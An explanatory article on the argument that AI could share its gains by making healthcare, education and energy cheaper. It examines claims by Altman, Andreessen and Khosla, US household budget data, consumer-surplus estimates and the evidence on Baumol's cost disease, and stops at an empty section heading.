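# Cheaper healthcare, education and energy as a way to share the gains from AI

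## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Making essentials such as healthcare, education and energy cheaper is one proposed way to share the gains from artificial intelligence (AI) across a whole population. Proponents argue that AI will let economies produce far more than they do now, and that much of the new income may go to the owners of companies and land, but that lower prices would still benefit people who own neither. The best-known statement of this argument is *Moore's Law for Everything*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2021). He wrote that a person can afford a good life either by getting more money, which makes that one person wealthier, or through falling prices, which make everyone wealthier.

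The title refers to the decades in which computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to picture housing, education, food and clothing halving in price at that pace. A year of college that costs $32,000 today would then cost $1,000 after a decade. He expected AI to bring this about because labour is the main cost at many points in the supply chain, and machines that do the work would remove it. In his example, robots build a house on land its owner already has, from materials they mine and refine on site with solar power. The house then costs little more than renting the robots, which is also cheap if other robots built them. The example leaves out the cost of land, which in many cities is a large part of the price of a house.

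Altman also noted that in the United States, televisions, computers and entertainment had become cheaper over the previous couple of decades, while housing, healthcare and higher education had become much more expensive. Redistribution alone would not work, he wrote, if those costs kept soaring. He did not explain why, but limited supply could be one reason. When the number of homes or hospital appointments can hardly grow, a cheque to every household lets them all bid more for the same supply, and landlords and providers end up with part of the money.

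Altman also argued that cheap goods would not be enough by themselves, because AI would shift power from labour to capital and, without new policy, leave most people worse off than they are today. Economists measure that shift with the labour share, the part of national income paid for work. The rest goes to owners of capital and land. If an economy doubles in size while its labour share drops from 60% to 25%, total pay falls by a sixth. He therefore proposed combining lower prices with a national fund that would pay every adult a dividend out of taxes on companies and land. He summarised the goal as "Everything necessary will be cheap, and everyone will have enough money."

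### The older problem of distribution

The idea that a rich society has more trouble sharing its output than raising it is much older than computing. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill gave a chapter to the "stationary state", an economy that has stopped growing, which many economists of his time dreaded. Mill argued that only backward countries still had much need of more production. In the most advanced ones, he wrote, "what is economically needed is a better distribution". He doubted that mechanical inventions had yet lightened anyone's daily work. He thought they had let a larger population live the same hard life and some manufacturers make fortunes. He wanted people to restrain population growth and laws to make fortunes more equal, partly by limiting what any one person could inherit.

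As Britain slid into the Depression, John Maynard Keynes argued in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that pessimists had mistaken growing pains for decline. He thought productivity, or output per unit of input (usually an hour of work), was rising faster than economies could adjust. He forecast that within a century the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly so. In the meantime he expected "technological unemployment", which arises when firms find ways to save labour faster than anyone finds new uses for it. He proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

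Keynes's hundred-year forecast has four years left to run. Output per person in Britain and the United States is already within the range he gave, but full-time employees there still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he expected. However, he limited the forecast to needs that people feel regardless of what their neighbours have, and accepted that the desire to be ahead of the neighbours might never be satisfied.

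In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum titled "The Triple Revolution". One of the three revolutions was "cybernation", the pairing of computers with automatic machines, which the signatories expected to give almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. They argued that Americans gained the right to consume through their jobs, and that this link was breaking. They asked for an adequate income for every family as a matter of right, alongside programmes of low-cost housing and public power. They were wrong about the timing, as American unemployment fell to about 3.5% over the next five years. But their account of what would happen to incomes if machines did displace most workers does not depend on when it happens, and present-day arguments for a basic income (a regular payment to everyone,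 in work or not) follow it closely.

All these writers looked to institutions such as inheritance law, working hours and a guaranteed income to share the gains. The idea that lower prices can share much of them is newer, and comes mostly from people who run or invest in technology companies.

### Prices as the means of sharing

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives prices the largest role. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that whenever a price falls, everyone who buys the product gains buying power, which is "the same as a raise in income". Economists use the term real income for what a person's income can buy, which rises when pay goes up or prices go down. The arithmetic is sound. If a household spends $200 a month on electricity and the price halves, it is at least as well off as if it had got a raise of $100 a month.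 But this holds only if the household buys the product and its pay stays the same.

A few months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen had described how the gains would spread. Higher productivity lowers prices, buyers spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates new industries and jobs. The owners of AI would sell it to everyone, because they earn the most from the largest possible market, the whole world. He pointed to Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the money to build cheaper models, and to the chatbots that companies were already giving away. He treated the fear of lasting job loss as old and mistaken, in a passage that links to the 1964 memorandum. He accepted that inequality is a problem, but blamed it on housing, education and health care, sectors that resist new technology and where government does the most to keep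 it out.

In March 2023, Andreessen had made the same point as a forecast of a world in which a flat-screen television that covers a wall costs $100 and a college degree costs $1 million (Fortune, 2023). This is a claim about relative price, which is the price of one thing measured against other things rather than in dollars. (If every price and every wage doubled overnight, no relative price would change.) Andreessen attributes the change to regulation. He argues that prices rise in regulated sectors and fall elsewhere, so the regulated sectors take up a growing share of the economy, eventually reaching 99%. Economists have a rival explanation, cost disease, in which rising wages elsewhere push up the price of services whose productivity grows slowly, with or without regulation. The difference matters here because deregulation would do little about price increases caused by cost disease.

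Andreessen disagrees with Altman about giving people money. He wrote in the manifesto that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals", and he expected technology to raise wages. By early 2025 he was discussing the opposite case. In a post reported by Frank Landymore of Futurism, he argued that if AI makes wages crash, it follows by logical necessity that productivity soars and prices "crash to near zero". That inference is plausible for things whose cost is nearly all labour and whose sellers compete hard, but much weaker for land and anything else whose supply cannot grow.

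The investor Vinod Khosla, founder of Khosla Ventures, expects even cheaper services than Andreessen does and sides with Altman on redistribution. In *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, he foresees near-free AI tutors for every child and near-free medical expertise for everyone. He estimates that within 25 years AI could do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs. He guesses that someone on $40,000 in that world might be able to buy substantially more than someone on $400,000 can now. But he writes that the technology, left to itself, will probably bring both abundance and wider income gaps, and that a basic income "may be the best equalizer". For Khosla, then, low prices are partly a way to make a basic income affordable, since each dollar of it buys more.

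By October 2025, Altman had become more selective about which prices he expected AI to lower. That month the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him on stage for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Housing had been Altman's worked example four years earlier, but he now said he saw no direct way for AI to make rents or home prices cheaper soon, and later in the interview he called housing "super hard". He said he would bet on lower food prices and would be very disappointed not to see them within a decade. He and Cowen disagreed about healthcare. Cowen expected people to spend a lot more on it, because they would have new treatments to buy and more years of life in which to buy them. Altman bet that they would spend less, because cures and very cheap treatments would replace chronic care that is expensive and does not work well.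 By the end he had softened this to saying that healthcare "goes down a bit".

### Cost, price and total spending

Cowen and Altman may have disagreed less than it seemed. Cowen forecast what people will spend on healthcare. Altman answered that they would spend less, and a few sentences later said that healthcare would get "cheaper", which is a different claim. The yearly bill can rise while the price of a given treatment falls, so Cowen's forecast and Altman's second claim could both be right.

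Suppose a hospital spends $300 to produce a scan, charges $400 for it, and does 100 scans a year. Total spending on scans is $40,000. New software then halves the production cost to $150. If the hospital still charges $400, it keeps the savings. Suppose instead that the price also halves, to $200, and doctors order three times as many scans because they are cheaper. Total spending then rises by half, to $60,000. Patients may be much better off if the extra scans find disease early, or hardly better off if the scans were unnecessary. Either way, whoever pays the bill, through insurance premiums or taxes, has less left for other things.

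Khosla illustrates a version of this with American physicians, whose yearly pay he puts at about $350 billion, roughly a million doctors at $300,000 to $400,000 each. If AI cut the cost of medical expertise by 90%, people would have to use ten times as much of it for total spending to stay the same. He says it is hard to know whether they would. People don't break more legs because orthopaedic care is cheap, but demand for mental healthcare, preventive care and the care of chronic illness already exceeds what doctors can supply. He contrasts medicine with accounting, where a company will not order ten audits because audits are cheap. Khosla accepts that gross domestic product (GDP), which counts goods and services at the prices people pay for them, could therefore shrink while people consume more.

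### The five premises

Put together, the case for sharing the gains through prices needs five things to be true.

1. **AI will raise output greatly.** Khosla's illustration is growth of 5% a year for 50 years, which would take American GDP per person to about $1 million.
2. **Essentials are where households are squeezed.** If the squeeze comes mainly from rent, cheap tutoring and cheap diagnosis will relieve less of it.
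3. **AI can cut the cost of producing those essentials.** AI itself is certainly getting cheaper: in Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. But a hospital or a school also pays for buildings and for people's time, and software has to reduce those costs as well before the whole service becomes cheap.
4. **The savings will reach buyers.** Altman told Cowen that profit margins on most goods and services would fall dramatically. That requires competition, and buyers who notice the price.
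5. **People will still have income to spend.** Andreessen's usual answer is that wages will rise. Altman and Khosla do not rely on wages, and would supply the income through a dividend or a basic income.

The argument needs all of its premises, so strong evidence for one does not make up for the failure of another. Most research has gone into AI's effect on output. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, December 2026), the University of Cambridge economist Diane Coyle complained that few economic studies of AI ask what higher productivity will be for. She argues that growth comes from meeting needs that people have and value, and that a technology stops driving growth once it has fully met a need. Between the middle of the nineteenth century and the late twentieth, the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to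 under half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP.

The complaint matters for the argument from prices because a growth rate does not show which goods have become cheap. An economy could grow at 5% a year on software and entertainment while the price of a hospital stay kept rising. A growth rate also does not show who has an income. Coyle cites scenarios from the AI company Anthropic in which growth ranges from 2.4% to 15.4% a year, with 12% unemployment in the fastest-growth scenario.

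## How much does a household gain when essentials get cheaper?

Andreessen's point that a price cut works like a raise leaves open how large the raise is. For a household whose pay stays the same, that depends mostly on its budget shares, the fractions of its spending that go to each kind of good. For small price changes the formula is simple:

*percentage gain in real income ≈ the sum, over all goods, of budget share × percentage fall in price*

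Suppose a family spends 8% of its budget on healthcare and 3% on energy. If healthcare becomes 5% cheaper and energy 10% cheaper, the gain is 0.08 × 5% plus 0.03 × 10%, or 0.7%. The family can buy everything it bought before and still have 0.7% of its budget left.

The formula understates the gain when prices fall a long way. If every price halved, it would give a gain of 50%, but the same pay would buy twice as much, a gain of 100%. If a good takes a share *s* of the budget and its price falls by a fraction *f*, the old purchases cost 1 − *sf* of what they did before, so the exact increase in purchasing power is a factor of 1/(1 − *sf*).

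Households gain a little more than they save on what they already bought, because they also buy more of whatever became cheaper. Suppose the household whose $200 electricity bill halved then uses 50% more electricity to keep the house warmer, which costs another $50. The extra warmth is worth at least $50 to the household, since it pays that much, but less than the $100 it would have cost at the old price, since the household didn't buy it then. If the warmth is worth $75, the household gains $25 on top of the $100 it saved.

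### What households spend on the three essentials

The average American household spent $81,905 in 2025, with 7.9% going to healthcare and 1.9% to education, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). Household energy (electricity, natural gas and heating fuel) cost $2,451 in 2024, or 3.1% of that year's spending, according to the Bureau's detailed tables. Together the three make up about 13% of an average budget, the same share as food. Fuel for cars would add another three percentage points.

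The Bureau also ranks households by income before tax and splits them into five equal groups. In 2025 the lowest fifth had incomes below $32,623, the middle fifth between $60,056 and $99,007, and the highest fifth above $160,635. The table gives dollar averages for 2025 and approximate spending shares for 2024.

| | Lowest fifth | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income before tax | $18,125 | $78,584 | $286,188 |
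| Average spending | $37,935 | $68,983 | $159,512 |
| Healthcare, share of spending | 9.7% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Education, share of spending | 2.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Household energy, share of spending | 4.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| All three | 16.6% | 13.3% | 12.1% |

The healthcare and education shares are calculated from the year-on-year changes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual report for 2024, by Meyers, Paulin and Thiel, and each group's total spending (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025). They should be right to within half a percentage point. The energy shares are rougher. The Bureau's *Urban de-meaned index relative and spending-share differences*, which adjusts incomes for household size, shows that the share of spending that went on electricity and gas in 2021 was about two percentage points higher for the lowest fifth than for the highest. The table adjusts the national average of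 3.1% for each group to fit that gap.

Poor households use less energy than others, but it takes up a larger share of their budgets. In 2019 the poorest tenth spent $965 on electricity, while the middle fifth spent about $1,450, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expenditures* (2025). By contrast, the Bureau found that the highest fifth spent $4,492 on education in 2024, more than five times as much as the lowest fifth. The lowest fifth still devotes a larger share to education than the middle does, probably because it includes many students. These averages also hide large differences between households, since most pay no tuition in a given year and a few pay tens of thousands of dollars.

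### Halving the prices, then making everything free

A household in the lowest fifth spends about $6,300 a year on healthcare, education and energy. If all three prices halve, it saves $3,150, or 8.3% of its budget, and its purchasing power rises by 9% (1/0.917 = 1.09). A household in the middle fifth spends about $9,200, so it saves $4,600 and its purchasing power rises by 7%.

If healthcare, education and energy were free, the poor household would save $6,300 and gain 20% in purchasing power, and the middle household would save $9,200 and gain 15%. Even a household that spent 18% of its budget on them, more than the average in any of these groups, would gain only 22% (1/0.82 = 1.22). Pay that grew 2% a year faster than prices would produce the same gain in ten years.

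Most of the gain also comes early. If prices halve every two years, as Altman imagined, the first halving saves the middle household $4,600 a year, the second another $2,300 and the third another $1,150. After a decade the household is saving $8,900 a year out of a possible $9,200, so further improvements in the technology can save it only about $300 a year more on these things.

The factor of 1.22 is a firm limit on how much more of *everything else* the household can buy. It leaves out the value of using more of the essentials, which could be large for someone who now skips dental work or lives in a cold house. It also leaves out anything that does not exist yet. A cheap cure for Alzheimer's disease would count for nothing in the formula, because no one spends money on one today. These are serious omissions, and including them would strengthen the optimists' case. But the limit still holds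 for the rest of the household's budget, because better health helps pay the rent only if it lets someone work.

### What households pay through employers and taxes

The survey counts only what households pay themselves, which is a small part of total spending on healthcare and education. Total US health spending was about $5.3 trillion in 2024, which is 18% of GDP, or around $39,000 per household. The average household paid $6,197 of this directly, including its own share of insurance premiums. Most of the rest came from employers' premiums and from public programmes such as Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Education takes roughly another 6% of GDP, or $13,000 per household, of which the average household pays $1,569 directly.

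Households bear nearly all of this in the end, through taxes and lower pay. Household energy adds about 1% of GDP, bringing the three essentials to a quarter of the economy. If they became free, and the people and equipment that now provide them moved to other work, the country could have a third more of everything else (1/0.75 = 1.33). Halving their cost would give it about 14% more.

Nearly all of the difference comes from healthcare and schools, because households pay their energy bills themselves. *Affordability and Household Expenses, Big and Small*, a study by Alexei Alexandrov published by an American bankers' trade group, added third-party spending to household budgets for 2013 to 2024. With that spending included, healthcare and shelter were the largest and fastest-growing expenses. Food and vehicles were also large, but everything else was relatively small, which suggests that cheaper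 tuition and electricity would matter far less to the average household than cheaper healthcare.

A particular family may gain more or less than the national average, because its gain depends on who pays for the service. When the price of treatment falls, patients who pay for it themselves gain at once. This includes insured people who have not yet reached their deductible, the amount they must spend each year before the insurance starts to pay. For everyone else, the saving goes first to a third-party payer (an insurer, employer or government that pays for a service someone else uses).

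Suppose a family's health plan costs $27,000 a year, of which the employer pays $20,000 and the worker $7,000, and cheaper treatment cuts the cost of the plan by 10%. The $2,700 then has several steps to go through:

- The insurer keeps the money until it sets the next year's premiums. Competition from other insurers can force those down. American law also makes insurers spend at least 80% to 85% of premiums on care and quality improvement, or refund the difference. Many large employers insure their own workers, and they get the saving directly.
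- Once the premium falls, the worker's contribution drops by $700, provided the employer keeps the same split.
- The employer now has the other $2,000. Most economists think that workers eventually get most of such savings as higher pay, because employers compete for staff and care about the total cost of each one. This can take years. It also depends on workers having other employers to go to, which is exactly what people who fear mass automation doubt.
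- Wages are taxable and employers' premiums are not, so a $2,000 raise might leave the worker with about $1,400.

Governments have more choice about what to do with a saving. If Medicare's costs fall, Congress can cut taxes, borrow less or spend the money on something else. A Medicaid patient who pays nothing for an operation gains nothing when it becomes cheaper, unless the programme then covers more people or more treatments. If AI made a state school cheaper to run, its district could lower property taxes or hire more teachers, and parents with little property would gain much more from the teachers. So for much of healthcare and most of schooling, legislators and officials would decide who benefits, and the price mechanism that Andreessen relies on would have little effect.

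### A price cut or a cheque?

Halving the prices of healthcare, education and energy would save the average household about $5,300 a year on what it pays for directly. A government could instead give every household $5,300 a year in cash for the same total cost. The table shows what each group would get, with that amount as a share of its pre-tax income in brackets.

| | Lowest fifth | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
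|---|---|---|---|
| Prices halve | $3,150 (17%) | $4,600 (6%) | $9,650 (3%) |
| Equal cash payment | $5,300 (29%) | $5,300 (7%) | $5,300 (2%) |

Lower prices help the poor most in proportion to income, but in dollars a household in the highest fifth gains three times as much as one in the lowest, because it buys more. Cash gives the lowest fifth about two-thirds more than the price cut does, and the middle fifth only slightly more.

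As percentages of income, the gains for the lowest fifth look larger than they should, because that group spends about twice its income. It includes retired people living on savings and people between jobs. Alexandrov found that the lowest two fifths consistently spent more than they earned. As a percentage of spending, the lowest fifth gains 8% from the price cut and 14% from the cash, so the cash is still worth more to it.

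The gain also depends on which price falls. Cheaper energy favours poor households, relative to their budgets, much more than cheaper tuition does. In 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share of spending that went on tuition, school fees and childcare was 2.3 percentage points lower for the lowest fifth of households than for the highest fifth. Making only university very cheap would be a poor way to reach people on low incomes, at least while so few of them go.

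Price cuts have some advantages that the table does not show. Medical bills vary widely between people, and cheaper treatment automatically gives the most to those who are ill, while an equal cheque gives a person with cancer the same as a healthy neighbour. Price cuts that come from better technology also need no tax to fund them and no vote to keep them going. Cash is an alternative to price cuts only when someone can choose between them, as when a government decides whether to subsidise tuition or pay everyone a dividend from a tax on AI companies. If the aim is to raise the incomes of the poorest, cash does more per dollar, provided it does not push up the price of things in short supply.

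### How much have buyers gained from innovation, and from AI?

The best-known evidence that buyers get most of the gains from new technology is a 2004 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) paper by the American economist William Nordhaus. He asked how much of the value of innovation had gone to innovators as profit above the normal return on their investment. According to NBER's summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, he estimated their share at about 2.2% for American business outside farming since the Second World War. Innovators captured about 7% at first, but their share shrank over time, as one would expect when rivals copy an idea.

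Nordhaus also considered the internet boom of the late 1990s. He supposed that the "new economy" made up 5% of output and that its productivity growth had jumped from 5% to 15% a year. If its entrepreneurs could keep 90% of the resulting gains, their companies would be worth about $6 trillion more, which is close to their actual rise in value between 1995 and 2000. But 90% is very hard to believe when he estimated that earlier innovators kept only 2.2%. People who value AI companies highly today may be making a similar assumption, and if they are right, customers will get a smaller share of the gains than they did from earlier inventions.

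The 2.2% figure is an average over half a century and many industries, so it may not fit a technology that a handful of companies control. It also covers only the innovators' extra profit. People who buy more gain more from lower prices, and landlords can take some of what buyers save, so the other 97.8% did not all go to the poor. For most of those years pay rose along with productivity, so the typical buyer also had more to spend.

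Some evidence suggests that AI companies will find it hard to keep much more. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Mark Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied spending on AI services using card payments by 174 million American consumers. About 2.9% of consumers paid for an AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. Between 20% and 45% of a provider's customers were still customers a year later, and switching rose when a rival released a major new model. The economists concluded that buyers will get a large share of the value unless one company's models become much better than the others'. This is good news for people who pay for chatbots, but it does not show that a hospital using the same model will charge its patients less.

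Several economists have estimated how much consumers already gain from AI by measuring consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate that Americans gained $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in about $7 billion from their generative AI products in the United States. The surplus is around $700 per household. On these numbers, the companies received about 7% of the combined value, before costs.

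A few enthusiasts can heavily influence the average in surveys of this kind. The blog post *what ai is actually worth* discusses one in which the average respondent valued AI at $124.50 a month, but the median (middle) respondent valued it at $11.40. Multiplied across all users, the average gives $172 billion a year and the median gives $16 billion. The average is the right measure for a national total if people's answers are accurate, but the median is more useful for judging how widely the gains are shared. The median comes to about $137 a year, which is 0.2% of what a middle-fifth household spends, compared with the 7% it would gain if the three essentials halved in price. A person who would have paid $11.40 a month for a free chatbot is also better off only in the sense of having the chatbot, and has no more cash than before.

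In October 2026 Paul Krugman and Noah Smith disagreed about whether AI was benefiting ordinary Americans. Krugman had written that AI does nothing for most of them and that hardly any of the benefits reach them. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) replied that Krugman had underestimated the jobs that data centres create and basically ignored the benefits to consumers, public finances and the wider economy. As precedents, he cited studies that found large consumer gains from online shopping and home internet access. He also showed that construction employment had grown since the AI boom began in late 2022, in absolute terms and as a share of the workforce, and that construction workers' real wages had risen since mid-2022.

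Smith is right that "nothing" is too strong, since even $11.40 a month across more than a hundred million users is a real benefit. But construction jobs help the people who get them while the work lasts, and do not make essentials cheaper. The internet studies give reason for hope about AI because they show that a new technology can bring consumers large gains, but they do not measure the gains from AI. Smith also wrote that AI's long-term effect on the distribution of income and wealth is still unknown.

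Economy-wide data also show little sign yet of the productivity gains needed before prices could fall generally. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, an assessment mostly completed in June, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judged that AI's effect on productivity growth had been small so far. They thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI. Meanwhile, some of the things data centres need, such as memory chips, had become more expensive.

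Some households may be paying more because of AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households*, a report from the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, Rishi Bharwani, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue that early uses of AI are shifting costs onto families through more convincing fraud, prices that sellers set using data about each customer, and higher prices for insurance and electricity. They list harms without weighing them against benefits. Still, a survey that asks people what a chatbot is worth to them would miss these kinds of costs, which also fall on people who never use one.

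## Why did healthcare and education get dearer while manufactured goods got cheaper?

To make healthcare and education cheap, AI would have to reverse a very long trend. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) tracks American prices from 1950 to 2016. The table shows some of the results, adjusted for general inflation, with each price set at 100 in 1950.

| | Real price in 2016 (1950 = 100) |
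|---|---|
| College tuition and fees | 586 |
| Elementary and secondary schooling | 534 |
| Healthcare | over 300 |
| Legal, accounting and other business services | over 300 |
| Car repair | 175 |
| New cars | about 50 |
| Home appliances | about 14 |

One explanation for this pattern is cost disease. The other is that governments restrict the supply of healthcare and education while subsidising demand for them. If cost disease is the main cause, prices should fall once AI can do enough of the work, but if policy is the main cause, they could stay high however good AI becomes.

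### How cost disease works

The idea comes from the American economist William Baumol, who had been studying the finances of theatres and orchestras. His *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it rises only occasionally. He thought the difference depended on whether buyers want the work itself or only its product. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting those hours. In teaching, the hours are much of what people are paying for. Parents worry when a class grows to 50 pupils because each child gets less of the teacher's attention.

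Suppose an hour of work produces *a* units of the slow service or *b* units of the manufactured good, and every worker earns the same hourly wage, *w*. If labour is the only cost and competition keeps prices down to cost, then:

*price of the service = w/a*

*price of the good = w/b*

*relative price of the service = (w/a) ÷ (w/b) = b/a*

The wage cancels out, so the relative price of the service equals the fast sector's productivity, *b*, divided by the slow sector's, *a*. If *b* grows by 2% a year and *a* stays constant, that relative price rises by 2% a year.

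For example, say an hour's work pays $20 and produces either one lesson or one chair, so each costs $20. New machines then let a worker make four chairs an hour. If pay rises to $80 an hour, a chair still costs $20 but a lesson now costs $80. If pay stays at $20, a lesson still costs $20 but a chair now costs $5. Either way, a lesson now costs as much as four chairs.

Teachers' pay rises in the first case even though they teach no more than before, because schools that refused to match factory wages would eventually lose their staff. Baumol thought pay in one occupation could lag behind the rest for a time, but not indefinitely unless the occupation was dying out.

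Helland and Tabarrok illustrate this with a Beethoven string quartet first played in 1826. Four musicians needed 40 minutes to play it then and still do, a total of 2.66 hours of labour. Helland and Tabarrok estimate that an American production worker earned $1.14 an hour in 1826 and $26.44 in 2010, after inflation. At those wages, the labour in one performance cost $3.02 in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010, about 23 times as much. The musicians' time became more expensive because they could have spent it on other work that had become far more productive.

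Whether a slow sector shrinks or grows depends on demand. Baumol expected services that people can do without, such as theatre and made-to-measure clothing, to shrink into luxuries or hobbies. If people kept buying a slow service in proportion to everything else, it would need an ever larger share of the workforce. He also put retailing in the slow group, but American shops later became much more productive with the help of barcodes, computerised stock control and very large stores. So a service can leave the slow group if someone finds a different way to provide it.

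### Dearer, but more affordable?

In both 1826 and 2010, a production worker had to work 2.66 hours to pay for the labour in one performance of the quartet. Over the same period, the hours of work needed to buy most other things fell sharply. A country of such workers could buy as many concerts as before and still have much more of everything else, which is why Helland and Tabarrok call cost disease "not a disease but a blessing". In their terms, the concert has become costlier but not less affordable.

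That is true of a whole society, and of anyone whose pay keeps up with the average, but it may not be true of someone whose pay falls behind. In the blog post *Followup On The Baumol Effect* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a factory worker and a farmer who both earn $10 an hour in 1960, when a concert costs $10. By 2010 the factory worker produces ten times as many widgets and earns $50 an hour, and the concert costs $50. The farmer still earns $10 an hour. The factory worker can still buy a concert with an hour's pay, but the farmer now has to work five hours for one, even though widgets cost half what they did in 1960.

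In Baumol's model this cannot last, because the farmer would find better-paid work. But Alexander points out that typical American pay has grown more slowly than productivity, so many people may be in a similar position to the farmer. Baumol said in 1967 that rising tuition caused serious hardship for students from lower-income families.

### The evidence for cost disease

Helland and Tabarrok began with schools, where public spending per pupil rose from $2,311 in 1950 to $12,673 in 2013 (both in 2015 dollars), while the mathematics scores of 17-year-olds barely changed after the late 1970s. There were only about 0.4 principals and administrators per 100 pupils, too few to account for much of the increase, though many people blame them. Over the same period, spending on instruction rose from $33,875 to $88,626 per teacher, or 2.6 times, and schools hired many more teachers per pupil. In percentage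 terms, the higher cost of each teacher, which cost disease predicts, accounts for a little over half of the growth in spending per pupil. The rest came from buying more of everything, above all smaller classes.

Helland and Tabarrok also found that the administrative share of spending at public colleges stayed between 15.7% and 17% from 1980 to 2014. The share spent on running buildings and grounds, which should include the cost of climbing walls and swimming pools, fell from 9% to about 7%. This is good evidence that administration did not crowd out teaching, but weaker evidence against waste, because spending on administration still grew with the total budget. Alexander complained that they stress the flat share when they discuss administration but the absolute increase when they discuss teachers, although the share spent on teachers was also flat.

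Real healthcare spending per person rose from $1,185 in 1960 to $10,363 in 2016. Helland and Tabarrok estimate that doctors' real incomes tripled in that time and that the number of doctors per person more than doubled, with similar changes for nurses. Spending growth slowed from 6.2% a year in the 1960s, when it was fastest, to less than 2% a year towards the end of the period. Cost disease can explain this slowdown, because wages and productivity in the rest of the economy also grew fastest in the early decades. The slowdown is hard to explain if the cause is hospital monopolies or lawsuits that have been getting steadily worse.

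Their broadest test compared growth in prices with growth in multifactor productivity across 139 industries between 1987 and 2016. Multifactor productivity is the output not explained by the labour, equipment, energy, materials and services an industry uses. Prices grew clearly more slowly in industries where productivity grew faster. They rose most in industries in both the bottom quarter for productivity growth and the top quarter for the share of college-educated workers. The amount of federal regulation had almost no relationship with prices. Market concentration, measured by the sales of the four largest firms, had a weak relationship with prices, which disappeared when they left out the tobacco industry and the petroleum and coal products industry.

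William Nordhaus had already found much the same in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), using industry data from 1948 to 2001. When an industry's productivity grew one percentage point a year more slowly than the average, its prices rose roughly one point a year faster, as the theory of cost disease predicts. The slow industries' output also shrank relative to the rest of the economy. But Americans bought more healthcare and education even as both became more expensive, so something besides cost disease must have kept demand growing.

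Rising income is one possible explanation. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that rich people sensibly spend a larger share of their income on health, because another year of life is worth more to them than a third car. But when Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied American regions where oil booms had raised incomes, they found that health spending rose by a smaller percentage than income. Subsidies, the other possible explanation, may therefore also play a part.

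These industry comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Statisticians calculate an industry's real output by dividing its sales by a price index. If the index misses an improvement in quality, such as quicker recovery from an operation, they overstate the price increase and understate productivity growth by the same amount. Such errors would make slow productivity growth and rising prices appear together even if the two were unrelated. The errors are probably too small to explain the whole pattern, since computers and hospitals really are very different, but they are likely to be largest in healthcare. The industries listed in Helland and Tabarrok's appendix include hospitals and doctors' offices but no schools or colleges, so the argument about education depends on their spending data.

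The comparisons also don't show why productivity grew slowly. If licensing rules stop hospitals from adopting a cheaper way to treat patients, the data will show slow productivity growth and rising prices. Baumol would attribute this pattern to the nature of the work, and Andreessen to the rules.

### Where wages do not fit the theory

Cost disease works through wages, so the wages of teachers, doctors and nurses should have risen a lot. In his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of Helland and Tabarrok, Alexander found official figures in which teachers' salaries were only 6% higher than in 1970, after inflation, while spending per pupil had more than doubled. His sources disagreed about whether doctors' real incomes had risen by about half since 1960 or hardly at all, and he noted that doctors' pay is only about a fifth of health spending.

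Part of the disagreement about teachers comes from differences in dates and definitions. Spending per teacher includes benefits as well as salary, and Helland and Tabarrok's series grew by far the fastest between 1950 and 1970, before Alexander's comparison begins. Cost disease therefore explains the rise in school costs well in the early decades. Since 1970, smaller classes, more support staff and more generous benefits explain more of the rise than salaries do.

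A more basic problem is that the price of the service in the model is *w/a*, so it cannot rise faster than the wage unless workers in the service become less productive. The economist Arnold Kling points out in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered* that prices in healthcare and education have risen faster than wages. According to Alexander, an average man had to work five months to pay for a year's tuition at a private college in 1971, and fourteen months in 2016. With a single wage for all workers and unchanged teaching methods, it should have taken five months in both years.

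Helland and Tabarrok answer that the pay of college graduates has risen much faster than other workers' pay, and that healthcare and education employ many graduates. In their figures, the real incomes of barbers and bus drivers have hardly changed since 1960, although those jobs have also had little productivity growth. This explanation is plausible and makes the theory fit the evidence better, but it also changes the theory. Rising factory productivity no longer explains the price of a degree unless we can also explain why skilled pay rose so much faster than other pay. Kling suspects that policy is part of the reason, because licensing protects people with credentials and subsidies go to the sectors that hire them.

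Even the growing pay gap probably doesn't explain all nine extra months. Published tuition exaggerates the increase, because colleges have raised their list prices and given larger discounts to students from poorer families. Taxpayers also began covering a smaller share of the cost of public colleges. Helland and Tabarrok show that students there paid about half of the cost in 2000 and nearly three-quarters in 2015. That shift would raise the price to students by half even if the colleges' costs did not rise.

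### Restricted supply and subsidised demand

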